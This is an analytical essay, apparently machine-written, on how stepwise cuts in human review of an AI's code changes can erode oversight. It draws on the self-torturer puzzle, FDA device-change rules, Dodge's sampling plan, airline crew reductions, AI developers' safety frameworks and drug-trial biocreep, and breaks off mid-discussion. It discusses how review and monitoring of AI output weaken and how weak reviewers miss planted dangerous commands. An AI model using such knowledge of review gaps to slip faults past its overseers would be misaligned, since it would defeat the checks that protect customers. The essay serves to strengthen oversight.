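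In some fields, failures are too rare to wait for. The driver-assistance architect works towards a target of one failure per 100 million hours, which for a single vehicle is more than 11,000 years of continuous driving. He said his field doesn't yet have the tools to make a proper safety case for AI. He proposes planning how to collect evidence over the next four or five software releases, instead of verifying each release at a single point in time.

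## The case for a fixed baseline

A manager who compares each proposal only with current practice is in much the same position as the self-torturer in Quinn's *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990). The self-torturer is paid $10,000 for each setting he moves up a dial that runs from 0 to 1,000, and he ends up willing to give back all the money to return to 0. Each week, before deciding whether to go up by one, he can try out and compare as many settings as he likes.

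Neighbouring settings feel the same to the self-torturer, so every week he can gain $10,000 without feeling any more pain. The reprinted version, *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1994), calls this "a clear and repeatable reason" to turn the dial. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, points out that the pain at the last setting needn't be extreme at any one moment to outweigh $10 million, because it is constant and lasts for the rest of his life.

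White puts the same question about any two settings, i and a higher one j:

Is (pain at j − pain at i) worth $10,000 × (j − i)?

The answer is always yes if j is the next setting after i, but it is no if i is 0 and j is 1,000. The self-torturer could have learned both answers in his first week of experiments, so he can't blame the result on bad luck or missing information.

Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, contrast the self-torturer with an amnesiac who faces the same choices but each week forgets his earlier ones and expects no later ones. The amnesiac ends in the same agony, yet each of his choices seems sensible given what he knew. New managers at a company can be in a similar position if nobody recorded the earlier cuts in human review. With a written baseline, they could see how much review had already been cut.

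### Choosing a stopping point in advance

Quinn's answer supports a fixed baseline fairly directly. The self-torturer, he argues, should choose a reasonable stopping point at the start and keep to it. If the self-torturer's strategy correctly anticipated all the facts, including what he would later prefer, it "still binds" when he gets there. Similarly, the company with 10 escaped faults a month would set a limit of, say, 20 before the first cut in review, and then refuse the step that would exceed it.

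Tenenbaum and Raffman ask what is wrong with changing one's mind slightly. Suppose the self-torturer plans to stop at setting 25 but goes on to 26 and stops there. She has more money, feels no different, and finds the setting acceptable, so it is hard to see why going on to 26 was irrational.

The objection that the line is arbitrary applies to almost any numerical limit. The University of Reading's *Why long term climate choices are hard to make* (2026) points out that the reasons for choosing roughly a certain number are often too vague to rule out one slightly higher or lower.

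The philosopher Michael Bratman thinks the self-torturer should keep to her plan because, if she abandons it at 25, she has little reason to expect to keep to any later one, and so should expect to reach the last setting and regret it. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that a rational person can see that the last setting is terrible and will stop before it, with or without a plan. That seems right for one rational person, but it is less reassuring about a company, where the next manager may accept the same argument for 22 that the last one accepted for 21.

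A simpler defence of a fixed limit doesn't depend on such predictions. Under the 20% rule, a limit of 20 ends the series after the third step and a limit of 21 ends it after the fourth. Any limit below 100 keeps the company from abolishing review, so the company can admit that it has no special reason to prefer 20 to 21.

The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh suggests that the self-torturer pick a setting at random from a range that is clearly safe. A company could set its limit the same way. It shouldn't then raise the limit from 20 to 21 just because 21 is hardly worse, since the same reasoning would justify going from 21 to 22.

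### If nobody made a plan

White thinks plans can't be the whole answer. A self-torturer who never makes a plan, assumes he will stop in time, and goes all the way to 1,000 has clearly gone wrong, even though he has broken no resolution.

On White's view, the self-torturer may take a step only if it could have been part of a plan that would have been reasonable at the start, whether or not he made such a plan. White thinks his mistake is to judge each setting against "the shifting baseline of its immediate predecessor" instead of comparing it with every earlier setting, back to 0. This supports a fixed baseline more strongly than Quinn's answer does, because it also applies to companies that never set one. A manager at such a company couldn't defend the twelfth cut in human review by saying that nobody had promised to stop at the eleventh.

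White borrows a method from the philosopher Erik Carlson to work out which plans are reasonable. The self-torturer should plan to stop at the highest setting that he prefers to every lower one. If he can't rank some of the settings, he should compare settings spaced far enough apart for him to have a clear preference, such as 0, 50, 100 and so on. If he prefers 300 to every earlier setting in that list, but clearly finds 350 worse than one of them, he should stop at 300.

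Spaced comparisons would also help the company with its noisy data. In the earlier example, it needed 22 months of counts both before and after the first step to see that step's effect. After four steps, escaped faults have risen from 10 a month to 21, and a single month's count differs from one under the original arrangement by about 1.9 standard deviations on average. If the company thinks the savings justify going from 10 to 21, but would rather have 21 than the 43 that escape after eight steps, it should stop after the fourth step, even though the fifth may look fine compared with the fourth.

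In *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, Portmore similarly argues that even if advancing is always the option that best satisfies the self-torturer's preferences, it doesn't follow that he always ought to advance.

### Whether the small losses are real

Other philosophers think the puzzle begins with a mistake about the individual steps. Arntzenius and McCarthy (1997), in *Self torture and group beneficence*, argue that Quinn's argument fails and that the usual theory of rational choice needs no revision. According to Tenenbaum and Raffman, Arntzenius and McCarthy give the self-torturer a trial period in which she describes each setting many times, as "slightly painful", "moderately painful" and so on, and counts how often she uses each description. These frequencies differ between the first and last settings, so they must also differ between at least one pair of adjacent settings. She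 might call one setting "slightly painful" 96.3% of the time and the next one 96% of the time. She should then expect slightly more pain at the higher setting, even if she can't feel the difference on any one occasion.

If the small losses are real, she can weigh each one against the money. If losses and gains simply add up, and a thousand steps together do more harm than good, then the average step does too. Some steps must therefore be bad even by themselves.

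A company that accepts this could do without a fixed baseline if it put a price on faults. Suppose each cut in review saves $33,000 of engineers' time a month and each escaped fault costs $6,000. Under the 20% rule, the sixth step adds five faults a month, costing $30,000, so it is worth taking. The seventh adds six, costing $36,000, so it isn't. Using only pairwise comparisons, the company would stop at about 30 escaped faults a month.

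This is a good reply to anyone who thinks pairwise comparison always leads to the unacceptable result. But the company has to count losses that are too small to detect in the time available. If the manager treats every undetected loss as zero, all thirteen steps look profitable.

Tenenbaum and Raffman object that the self-torturer may care only about how she feels now, rather than about the record of her descriptions. They also object that the approach implies she should at some point refuse the money even if she will never get another offer, which seems wrong when the extra pain is so slight. Their most interesting objection is about a smoker for whom each cigarette has the same tiny, independent chance of causing cancer and gives the same pleasure. Each choice is then identical, so the usual theory seems to imply that the smoker should either never smoke or always smoke. They think it can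 be perfectly reasonable to smoke a few and quit.

Engineers make a similar choice when they let an urgent change through without review. If each waiver carries a 1-in-10,000 chance of a disaster, 5,000 waivers carry about a 39% chance of at least one. A company that can put a price on the disaster could accept the "always or never" verdict, since the price determines whether a waiver is worth it. Most companies would probably find it easier to agree that 39% is too high than to agree on a price for a 1-in-10,000 chance. They would then need to limit the total number of waivers, but not to compare anything with a past arrangement.

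### Why small losses drop out of the comparison

Voorhoeve and Binmore, in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, agree that some neighbouring settings must differ. They explain why people who know this may still turn the dial every time.

The explanation uses a shortcut studied by Amos Tversky and Ariel Rubinstein. Someone choosing between two options first checks whether one is better in every respect. If neither is, and the options are similar in one respect but different in the other, the person ignores the similar one and decides by the other. The person uses another method only if this doesn't settle the choice.

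Suppose an employer scores three applicants on intelligence and experience, treats scores one point apart as similar, and chooses by intelligence when the shortcut doesn't decide.

| Applicant | Intelligence | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 6 |
| B | 3 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 2 |

Applicants A and B are similar in intelligence, so the employer chooses A, who has more experience. For the same reason, the employer prefers B to C. But A and C differ in both respects, so the employer goes by intelligence and prefers C to A. Tversky got experimental subjects to choose in this circular way, and when he told them, they typically thought they had made a mistake.

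The self-torturer ignores the added pain at each step because the amounts before and after are similar, then finds at the end that pain matters most. Similarly, a manager who treats 10 and 12 escaped faults as similar, and sees that a cut in review would save hundreds of hours, would approve it without asking whether those hours are worth two more escaped faults.

Voorhoeve and Binmore suggest valuing every setting against setting 0, without valuing similar settings one after the other. In their example, moving from 0 to setting 11, which brings $110,000 and a slight chance of discomfort, is worth $60,000 to the person. She would pay up to $50,000 to avoid moving from 0 to setting 749, which brings $7.49 million and great pain, so setting 11 is better. She can check this by valuing both settings against setting 1,000 instead. If the two rankings differ, she should ask which judgement she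 trusts more.

This supports measuring against a fixed baseline, but not any particular one. A company could compare its arrangements with full review and then, as a check, with no review. Voorhoeve and Binmore also note that the method fails for settings close to the baseline, because the person will treat those as similar to the baseline too. Right after the first cut in review, comparing with full review is the same as comparing with the previous arrangement. The benefit comes later, when the previous arrangement is far from full review.

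### When no single approval is the mistake

Tenenbaum and Raffman don't think the self-torturer has to go wrong at any particular setting. They compare her with someone writing a book, who has to work on it often but not at any particular moment. The writer can read one more newspaper article on a Sunday afternoon and still finish the book, but not if she always reads one more. They call such an aim a vague project. Someone can fail at a vague project through a pattern of choices without making a mistake in any one of them. Tenenbaum and Raffman call this "top-down irrationality".

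Their account allows a choice to be right if made once but wrong if made repeatedly. Barry, who has chronic back pain, is offered $100,000 for a single injection that will make the pain imperceptibly worse. He should probably accept, because he won't get another such offer. The self-torturer will get many more, so her project of living without much pain permits her to refuse a similar offer. By the same reasoning, a manager could refuse a cut in review that would be acceptable if it were the last.

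But the account doesn't tell the manager when to refuse, so it supports only attention to the total. White objects that such permission must have limits. If a nearby nuclear plant is leaking radiation, you shouldn't stay in your office to work on an article you could easily write at home, even though you will have to write at some point. Elson raises a more basic objection in *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*. If vague projects only produce versions of the heap paradox, they give no reason to revise the theory of rational choice. He argues that the attempt to show otherwise fails even for the self-torturer.

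In another of Tenenbaum and Raffman's examples, someone who wants to buy milk has seven shops on the way home. No particular shop is necessary at first, but after passing six, the person has to stop at the seventh. A vague aim for review is like their book example, but a limit of 20 escaped faults a month is more like the milk, because everyone can see when the last chance to stop cutting review comes.

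Andreou (2005) applies the puzzle to groups in *Environmental Damage and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*. She argues that even a group with no conflict among its members can ruin its surroundings by following understandable preferences, if the effect of each act is negligible. People often explain environmental damage by conflict instead, since each person gains from polluting and others bear the harm. The University of Reading gives the example of a drive for fun in a gas-guzzling car, which the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argues causes no meaningful harm in normal circumstances.

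If Andreou is right, a company with no competitors and no internal disagreements could still cut its review to nothing. Easing the pressure to save time would slow the process without removing its cause. This is another reason to watch the total, but it doesn't settle whether to use a baseline, a price or a plan.

### What to hold fixed

If the company uses a fixed baseline, it could fix the number of escaped faults, the share of faults caught, or the evidence it requires before a step. These choices can lead to opposite verdicts, especially when the AI improves.

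As before, the company begins with 100 serious faults a month and a catch share of 90%. It considers three rules: at most 12 escaped faults a month, a catch share of at least 88%, and a three-month trial of every step using the AI model now in use. The table shows the result of applying each rule to three proposed cuts.

| Situation | Serious faults a month | Escaped after the step | Catch share after the step | At most 12 escape | Share at least 88% | Three-month trial |
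|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better model, trial finished | 40 | 8 | 80% | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Better model, installed last week | 40 | 8 | 80% | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Original model, twice the work, trial finished | 200 | 22 | 89% | Fails | Passes | Passes |

**The number of escaped faults** is closest to what harms customers, but it also changes for reasons unrelated to review. In the last row, about 20 faults a month were already escaping before the proposed step, so the company would have to add review to get back under its limit. It could avoid this by counting faults per 10,000 changes, but customers would still receive twice as many faults. In the second row, a limit on this number would let the company cut review before anyone knows whether the new model is really better.

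**The catch share** measures the protection that remains if the AI gets worse. But it can also change when the AI changes and review stays the same. Suppose the AI makes 100 faults. Reviewers stop 95% of the 80 that are easy to spot and 70% of the 20 that are hard, or 76 + 14 = 90 in all, so the catch share is 90%. A better model then makes only 10 easy faults and the same 20 hard ones. The reviewers work exactly as before and stop 23.5 of the 30 on average. Their catch share falls to 78%, even though an average of 6.5 faults now escape instead of 10.

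Planting known faults avoids this problem because the company can keep the mix of easy and hard ones the same. It also makes the case for comparing with the start rather than with last quarter. If the company plants n faults under each of two arrangements with catch shares p and q, the standard deviation of the measured difference is

√(p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/n)

For a drop in the share of planted faults caught from 90% to 88% to reach two standard deviations, a company would have to plant about 2,000 faults under each review arrangement. For a drop from 90% to 80%, it would need only 100. A company with a modest testing budget could therefore miss five separate two-point losses but detect their sum by comparing the latest arrangement with the original.

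Fixing **the evidence required before a step** guards against asking for less proof each time because the last step went well. If the first cut needed a three-month trial, so does the tenth. But this baseline doesn't stop losses from adding up, so it has to go with a limit on the total. Without one, thirteen excellent trials could each show that a cut raises escaped faults by no more than 20%, and the company would still end with no review.

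The company could use all three if it gave the catch share a more modest job. Suppose that in the worst plausible case the AI goes back to making 100 serious faults a month, and the company could put up with 40 escaping a month for the time it takes to notice and respond. The minimum catch share would then be

1 − 40/100 = 60%

With that minimum, the first proposal in the table passes every rule, and the second has to wait for its trial. The company benefits from the better model without depending on it completely. The weak point is that the company has to estimate the worst case before it happens.

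### Whether a baseline protects a bad status quo

If a company has reviewed its AI badly from the beginning, a fixed baseline might seem to preserve the bad arrangement. This is a serious problem if the baseline is a practice, such as "an engineer reads every change". That baseline would have prevented the hurried engineers in the earlier example from dropping routine approvals.

A baseline can instead be an outcome, such as a limit on escaped faults. This leaves open who reads what, so the company can replace people with automated tests wherever it can show that the tests work as well. The limit needn't match the company's original performance. If 30 faults a month were escaping at the start and the company thinks 20 is the most it can defend to customers, it can set the limit at 20 and allow no cuts to human review until it meets that limit.

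Defenders of current practice point out that a fixed limit also lets a company's performance improve and then slip back to the limit. The company could prevent this by lowering the limit whenever performance improves and never raising it. It would have to base the limit on a long average, though, because matching the limit to its best month would soon hold it to a standard it had met only by luck. With a true average of 10 escaped faults a month, about half of all two-year periods will include at least one month with four or fewer by chance alone.

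### Replacing a stale baseline

Even a well-chosen baseline can become outdated if the AI starts to do a different kind of work or makes faults unlike the ones the company plants. Quinn's rule allows for this, since a plan binds only if it correctly anticipated the facts. White likewise drops the requirement to act on an earlier reasonable plan if relevant circumstances have changed in ways nobody could reasonably have foreseen.

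The exception could be large for AI, because companies often can't predict what next year's models will do. But they can still expect managers to propose further cuts in review. A surprising new model may justify changing how the company measures faults without justifying ignoring how many faults review used to stop.

Rebaselining means openly replacing a fixed baseline with a new one under a stated rule. To do it fairly, the company has to measure the old and new baselines side by side. Suppose it allows the share of planted faults it catches to fall at most ten points below the share caught under its original arrangement, in which engineers read everything. Suppose also that the planted faults have become too easy. The company then prepares a harder set and has some engineers review changes in the original way for the test.

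| Arrangement | Old planted faults | New planted faults |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 77% |
| Current | 84% | 70% |

The new reference should be 77%, which puts the minimum at 67%, three points below the current arrangement's 70%. If the company had tested only the current arrangement and used that result as the new baseline, the minimum would have dropped to 60%. The company would have appeared only to update a test, but the seven points already lost would no longer have counted toward the allowed loss.

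If 400 planted faults are hidden among 4,000 changes in the test, and each change takes half an hour to review in the original way, the review would take 2,000 hours, or about a month's work for 12 engineers. Some companies may no longer have 12 engineers who can review this way. A company that expects to rebaseline should therefore keep some people in practice, and keep enough of the original instructions and tools to run the old arrangement again.

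### When rebaselining becomes the chain

If each new baseline is a little looser than the last, the company is back to pairwise comparison, only at a slower pace. The losses tolerated at each replacement add up, as they do in Lonkar's formula for AI agents.

If the company halved the tolerance at each replacement, allowing two points at the first, one at the second, half a point at the third and so on, the total loss would stay below four points, however often it rebaselined. But small tolerances are hard to enforce, because to detect a loss of half a point from a catch share of 90%, the company would have to plant nearly 30,000 faults under each arrangement.

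It is more practical to measure every new baseline against the original arrangement than against the most recent baseline. Replacing a baseline then changes the test, but all losses still count, and errors from one replacement don't carry over to the next. White's rule supports this approach. When the reasonable plans for different periods conflict, he gives priority to the plan that covers the longest period for which the person was in a position to plan.

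The company also needs to control when it rebaselines. A manager whose proposal has just failed will easily find reasons to think the baseline is out of date. The company could list the acceptable reasons in advance, such as a new type of work or a planted set that reviewers have learned to recognise, and give the decision to someone who gains nothing from the saved time. If it also bars rebaselining while a proposal is pending, nobody can change the baseline to get a particular cut approved.

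A company could still loosen its rebaselining rules one small amendment at a time. Requiring it to publish each amendment together with the total change since the first baseline would at least make that visible. The work may also eventually change so much that nobody can meaningfully run the original arrangement. The company then can't measure its old baseline, but its current arrangement shouldn't become the new one by default. It would have to determine, as it would for a new system, how many faults its customers could accept and whether its current review keeps faults below that number.

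## Rules that tie reduced checking to a fixed limit

Makers of medical devices in the United States decide for themselves which device changes need government review. A maker could turn a safe device into a dangerous one through many small changes that nobody outside the company sees. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore tells makers to compare every changed device with the version it last cleared for sale, however many versions have come in between.

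### Changes to a cleared medical device

Many medical devices reach the US market through a 510(k), a submission in which the maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale, called a predicate. After clearance, the maker needs a new 510(k) for any change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or for a major change in the device's intended use. It can introduce other changes after documenting them.

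FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017) sets out how a maker should decide:

1. If the maker intends the change to affect safety or effectiveness significantly, it should submit, even if the change is an improvement.
2. If not, it assesses the risks, including unintended ones. A new way of sterilising a device might weaken its materials, for example.
3. If the change still seems minor, routine tests have to confirm this, and an unexpected result reopens the question. Good test results can't excuse a change that could significantly affect safety.

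The maker compares the changed device with the most recently cleared version, which the FDA calls the "original device". Suppose a bedside monitor sounds an alarm five seconds after a patient's heart stops, and an extra delay of three seconds would be significant. One software update raises the delay to seven seconds and the next raises it to nine. Each adds only two seconds, so both would pass if compared only with the version before. But the second update makes the alarm four seconds later than in the cleared version, so the maker has to submit it to the FDA.

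Under this rule, a maker gains nothing by splitting a large change into small ones. In its guidance, the FDA advises a maker that makes several changes at once to assess each one separately and all of them together. A new submission should also describe earlier changes that didn't need their own submission, if they concern details that the first submission covered. For example, the FDA would expect it to include a reworded warning but not a new resistor on a circuit board.

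According to FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), a change that only returns software to its last cleared specification probably needs no new submission, though the maker should still check its effects. A company could similarly require managers to get approval before cutting human review below the baseline, but let them restore it without approval.

The rule fixes the reference but is vague about how far a device can depart from it, and the FDA acknowledges that it and device makers sometimes interpret "significant" differently. Another weakness is that makers judge their own changes, using guidance that is not legally binding, although the underlying regulation is.

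The reference also moves whenever the FDA clears a new version. If the agency accepts the monitor with a nine-second delay, the maker will measure its next update from nine seconds. This is rebaselining, and losses could still build up over successive clearances. But an outside body has to agree to each new reference, and a device that nobody has resubmitted keeps its old one, which for some devices is a version that was on sale before May 28, 1976.

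### Changes that the FDA approves in advance

A maker of AI software may want to retrain its model every few months, and a new submission each time would be slow. In 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to authorise future changes along with the device, through a "predetermined change control plan". The FDA's current guidance on such plans for AI is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). A plan describes the intended changes, their benefits and risks, and how the maker will develop and test them.

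*FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that a plan could let a maker retrain a patient-monitoring model to give fewer false alarms, but not add a new kind of prediction. A plan could also let a maker extend a tool that examines skin lesions to more smartphones if their cameras meet a minimum standard, but not start offering a tool for clinicians directly to patients.

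If another device uses this one as its predicate, it has to be compared with the version from before the plan's changes. The U.S. Code contains the same rule, so the guidance couldn't relax it. An updated version can become a predicate only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission. Brown and Szewczyk add that the maker has to assess the risks of the planned changes both individually and cumulatively.

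The previous version of the guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), also recommended that the maker test an updated model against both the original, unmodified device and the last modified version.

A company could test a proposed cut in human review the same way. It would compare the proposed arrangement with the original one to enforce its limit on the total loss, and with the current one to decide whether this cut is worth the savings.

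Under the 2024 guidance, if an update misses a criterion that the maker set in advance, the maker records the failure and doesn't release the update. The maker may repeat the test only if it finds that the cause of the failure had nothing to do with the plan. Most changes to the plan itself need a new submission. Selling a device that departs from its authorised plan would generally be illegal.

When a maker submits a device that it has updated under a plan, it has to summarise the updates, but the FDA doesn't intend to review again whether they were adequate. Once the agency clears the device, the updates become part of the new reference. If the tests in the original plan were too weak to detect a loss, that loss becomes part of the reference too.

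### Dodge's sampling plan

The FDA's rules need someone to judge whether a change is significant. In *A Sampling Inspection Plan for Continuous Production* (1943), the engineer Harold Dodge described a rule for factories that reduces and restores checking automatically:

1. Check every item until i items in a row are good.
2. Then check only a fraction f of the items, chosen at random.
3. As soon as a check finds a fault, return to step 1.

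To see how much checking this involves, suppose each item has the same probability p of being faulty, whatever happened to the others. The probability that i items in a row are good is (1 − p)^i. A period of full checking lasts, on average,

(1 − (1 − p)^i) / (p(1 − p)^i) items

and a period of sampling lasts 1/(fp) items. The inspector checks everything in the first period and a fraction f in the second. Over many such cycles, the average fraction checked is

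F = f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − p)^i)

If the inspector recognises every fault in the items checked and corrects it, faults get through only in the unchecked items, and the outgoing fault rate is

p(1 − F)

The table gives the results for i = 100 and f = 0.1.

| Fault rate before checking | Average share checked | Fault rate after checking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 11% | 0.09% |
| 0.5% | 15% | 0.42% |
| 1% | 23% | 0.77% |
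| 2% | 46% | 1.09% |
| 3% | 70% | 0.90% |
| 5% | 95% | 0.25% |
| 10% | almost 100% | 0.002% |

The outgoing fault rate never rises above about 1.1%, a peak it reaches when about 2% of incoming items are faulty. At lower incoming rates there are fewer faults to miss, and at higher rates the inspector keeps finding faults and so rarely leaves full checking.

This limit is fixed and holds even if nobody knows the true fault rate. The factory can calculate the 1.1% from i and f before it makes any items. The limit doesn't depend on last month's performance, so it can't loosen gradually.

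For the company whose AI makes 10,000 changes a month, though, 1.1% would mean about 109 escaped faults, far above a limit of 20. To bring the worst case down to 20 while still sampling one change in ten, the company would need about 550 good changes in a row before sampling began. If 1% of changes were faulty, it would then check about 97% of all changes. If a better AI made serious errors in only 0.1% of its changes, the company would check about 16%, and that share would rise again if the AI got worse.

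### When the guarantee fails

Dodge's limit assumes that the inspector never misses a fault in an item he checks. Suppose the reviewers instead catch a fraction c of the faults they see. They now find a fault in only cp of the changes they check, so the formula becomes

F = f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − cp)^i)

and the outgoing fault rate becomes p(1 − cF).

Missed faults reach customers, and they also count as good changes, which moves the company into sampling sooner. In Anthropic's test with planted commands, the paid testers refused only 13.6% of the dangerous ones. With that catch rate, i = 100 and a true fault rate of 2%, reviewers would check 13% of changes, compared with 46% if they caught every fault. Nearly all the faults would get through, and the record would contain long runs of changes marked as good.

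Even good reviewers can't restore the guarantee, because i and f no longer set a ceiling on the outgoing rate. If reviewers catch 90% of faults and the AI gets 20% of its changes wrong, they will check almost everything, but 2% of the changes will still go out with a fault. A company that plants known faults can estimate c and allow for it, but it has to keep measuring c because reviewers may become less careful.

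The guarantee also fails if faults aren't independent. A hundred good changes in a row are evidence about the next change only if the AI is still doing the same kind of work. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the AI makes no errors during full checking, but the company gives it harder work as soon as sampling begins, and it gets all of that work wrong. On average, nine faulty changes go out before the reviewers sample one and catch it. Including the 100 good changes and the one caught, that is nine released faults in 110 changes, or 8.2%, more than seven times the promised limit.

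A simple precaution is to use a separate plan for each kind of work, so that finding no errors in a series of help pages doesn't reduce the checking of payment code. The company should also return to full checking whenever it installs a new model.

A more practical difficulty is having enough reviewers to return to full checking. With i = 100, f = 0.1 and a fault rate of 1%, full checking lasts for an average of 173 changes, and the sampling that follows lasts for an average of 1,000. At half an hour per change and 10,000 changes a month, the average workload would occupy about seven engineers. But the 173 changes arrive in about half a day and need 87 hours of reading, which would take seven engineers more than a day and a half. Unless the changes can wait, someone will be tempted to skip the return to full checking, which the 1.1% limit depends on.

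### Flying with one pilot at the controls

Some aircraft makers want to let one pilot fly a large airliner alone during the cruise while the other rests, an arrangement called extended minimum-crew operations. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of the idea, *Extended Minimum Crew Operations – Single Pilot Operations*. The study concluded in 2025 that, with today's cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that the arrangement would be as safe as current flights with two pilots at the controls.

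The difficulties included a lone pilot who falls asleep or becomes incapacitated, and a resting pilot who is still groggy when an emergency starts. A lone pilot also has nobody to notice a mistake, much like an AI whose work is no longer reviewed by a human.

The study found insufficient evidence that the new arrangement would be as safe as the existing one, and under EASA's test this counts against the change. It didn't find that the change would cause a particular number of extra accidents. The opposite rule would allow the change until someone proved it harmful, but airliner accidents are so rare that finding out could take many years.

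However, airliners once carried a navigator, a radio operator and a flight engineer as well as two pilots. Airlines removed these three jobs one after another as equipment took over the work, and flying became much safer over the same decades. This history partly supports judging each step against current practice, since a regulator that had insisted on five people would have gained little. But several successful cuts don't establish that the next one is safe, because the last cut still left two pilots who could check each other, while the next would leave one pilot with no one to check them for part of the flight.

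### Limits that AI developers set for themselves

AI developers publish safety policies with thresholds for when a model's abilities call for stronger protection. Some of these thresholds are measured against a baseline from a fixed date. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, one threshold was based on how much a model helps novices create known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Another, for AI that speeds up AI research, was based on how OpenAI's researchers compared with their own 2024 baseline.

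The dates matter because the tools keep improving. With a fixed date, small gains from one model to the next still count towards the threshold.

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used a reference that changed only when a model had a comprehensive assessment. A new model needed such an assessment if it was notably more capable than the last model assessed. One sign of this was four times as much "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with better training methods. If each new model had three times the effective compute of its predecessor, comparing each model only with its predecessor would never trigger an assessment. Anthropic's rule would trigger one at the second new model, which would have nine times the effective compute of the last one assessed. The FDA's rule for devices has the same structure, except that Anthropic did the assessing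 itself.

Other commitments depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed the company to lower its own requirements if another developer released a dangerously capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI first had to rigorously confirm that this had happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also had to announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

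These conditions are stricter than a promise to match competitors. They would stop two developers from undercutting each other in turn, since each would have to keep stronger safeguards than the other. But if a third developer with no such rule becomes the least careful and keeps lowering its safeguards, the minimum for everyone else falls with it.

The February 2025 version of Meta's Frontier AI Framework had a less obvious link to competitors. Its thresholds depended on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome. A model could stop meeting that condition once similar models were available elsewhere, even if it could still do just as much harm.

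Anthropic has gone furthest in changing an earlier commitment. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but in February 2026 it replaced that policy with version 3.0, which relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the new version dropped the pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor.

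The best argument for this change is also the argument for using current practice as the reference. If Anthropic stops while others continue, the world still gets the dangerous systems, from developers who may be less careful. A pause could then achieve little or even do harm. This may be right about any single decision. But every leading developer can reason this way and continue because the others do, at a level of risk that all would have rejected at the start, and the original pledge was supposed to hold in exactly that situation.

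A developer can also change a limit shortly before it would apply. In May 2025, about a week before releasing its most capable model, Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard that would apply to it. The standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders, meaning employees with unusual access or skill. Anthropic listed the amendment in the policy's record of changes and may have had good reasons for it, since protecting against such insiders is very hard. A rule against rebaselining while a decision is pending would still have made Anthropic wait to amend the standard.

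A device maker that wants to change its plan has to go to the FDA, and an airline that wants one pilot at the controls has to persuade a regulator. But an AI developer usually sets its own limit, judges for itself whether it has reached that limit, and can change it without anyone else's agreement.

Requiring developers to publish their safety frameworks makes it hard for them to loosen a limit quietly, but they can still loosen it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, imposes this requirement on large developers. If a developer makes a material change to its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

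Without waiting for a regulator, a company that reviews its AI's code could make its limit harder to raise. It could write into its customers' contracts both the limit of 20 escaped faults a month and an outside auditor's right to count them. A manager who wanted to raise the limit to 25 would then need the customers' consent.

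## Whether chains of comparisons drift in practice: drug trials and medical devices

A company that compares each cut in review only with the last one could eventually lose most of its review. The best evidence on how often such chains go wrong comes from medicine. A new drug often only has to be no more than slightly worse than the current one, and a new medical device often only has to be similar to an earlier one. Researchers have worried for more than twenty years about where a long series of such comparisons could lead.

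### How a non-inferiority trial works

When a serious disease already has an effective treatment, doctors generally consider it unethical to give some patients a placebo, so researchers compare a new treatment with the current one. In a non-inferiority trial, they try to show that the new treatment is not worse than the current one by more than a margin they set in advance. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* (Mo, Lim and colleagues, 2020) explains that a slightly less effective treatment can be worth having if it is safer, cheaper or more convenient. Managers similarly cut human review because the hours saved may be worth a few more missed faults.

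Suppose the current drug cures 80% of patients and the margin is 10 percentage points. In the trial, the new drug cures 78%, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 7 points worse to 3 points better. The new drug passes because even the lower end of the interval is within the margin. In a smaller trial, the same cure rates might give an interval from 12 points worse to 8 points better, and the drug would fail.

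Biocreep is a gradual decline in effectiveness towards that of a placebo over several such trials, as each slightly worse drug becomes the comparison for the next. If a placebo cures 50% of patients, three drugs that each lose the full 10 points would be enough to reach that rate. Some members of the US Congress were concerned about this and prompted a government study of how the FDA used non-inferiority trials.

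The test makes such a slide less likely than the margin suggests. With an interval 10 points wide, as in the larger trial, a drug that is really 10 points worse passes only 2.5% of the time. A drug that is 5 points worse passes half the time, but falling from 80% to 50% would take six of those in a row, and if each got one attempt, the chance of all six passing would be 1 in 64. The company in the earlier example lacked this protection because its 20% rule accepted every step that used the whole margin.

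### A thousand simulated chains

In *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010) simulated 1,000 chains of trials for each combination of assumptions to find out when biocreep happens. Each chain began with a trial of one drug against placebo, followed by ten non-inferiority trials of new drugs.

Everson-Stewart and Emerson measured a drug's effect with a hazard ratio, which compares how quickly patients in two groups have a bad outcome such as death. The first drug had a true ratio of 1.5, so patients on placebo had bad outcomes at 1.5 times the rate of patients on the drug. A ratio of 1 means no effect. The researchers counted a drug as ineffective if its true ratio was 1.10 or less, and as harmful if it was below 1.

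Each new drug had to keep at least half of the current standard's estimated effect over placebo. With effects measured as logarithms of hazard ratios, the requirement was

(new drug's advantage over the standard) + ½ × (standard's advantage over placebo) > 0

and the whole 95% confidence interval for this sum had to be above zero. The new trial supplies the first term. The second comes from the earlier trials, all the way back to the one with a placebo. So the test wasn't a purely pairwise comparison, because it carried forward an estimate of the original effect, along with the uncertainty in that estimate.

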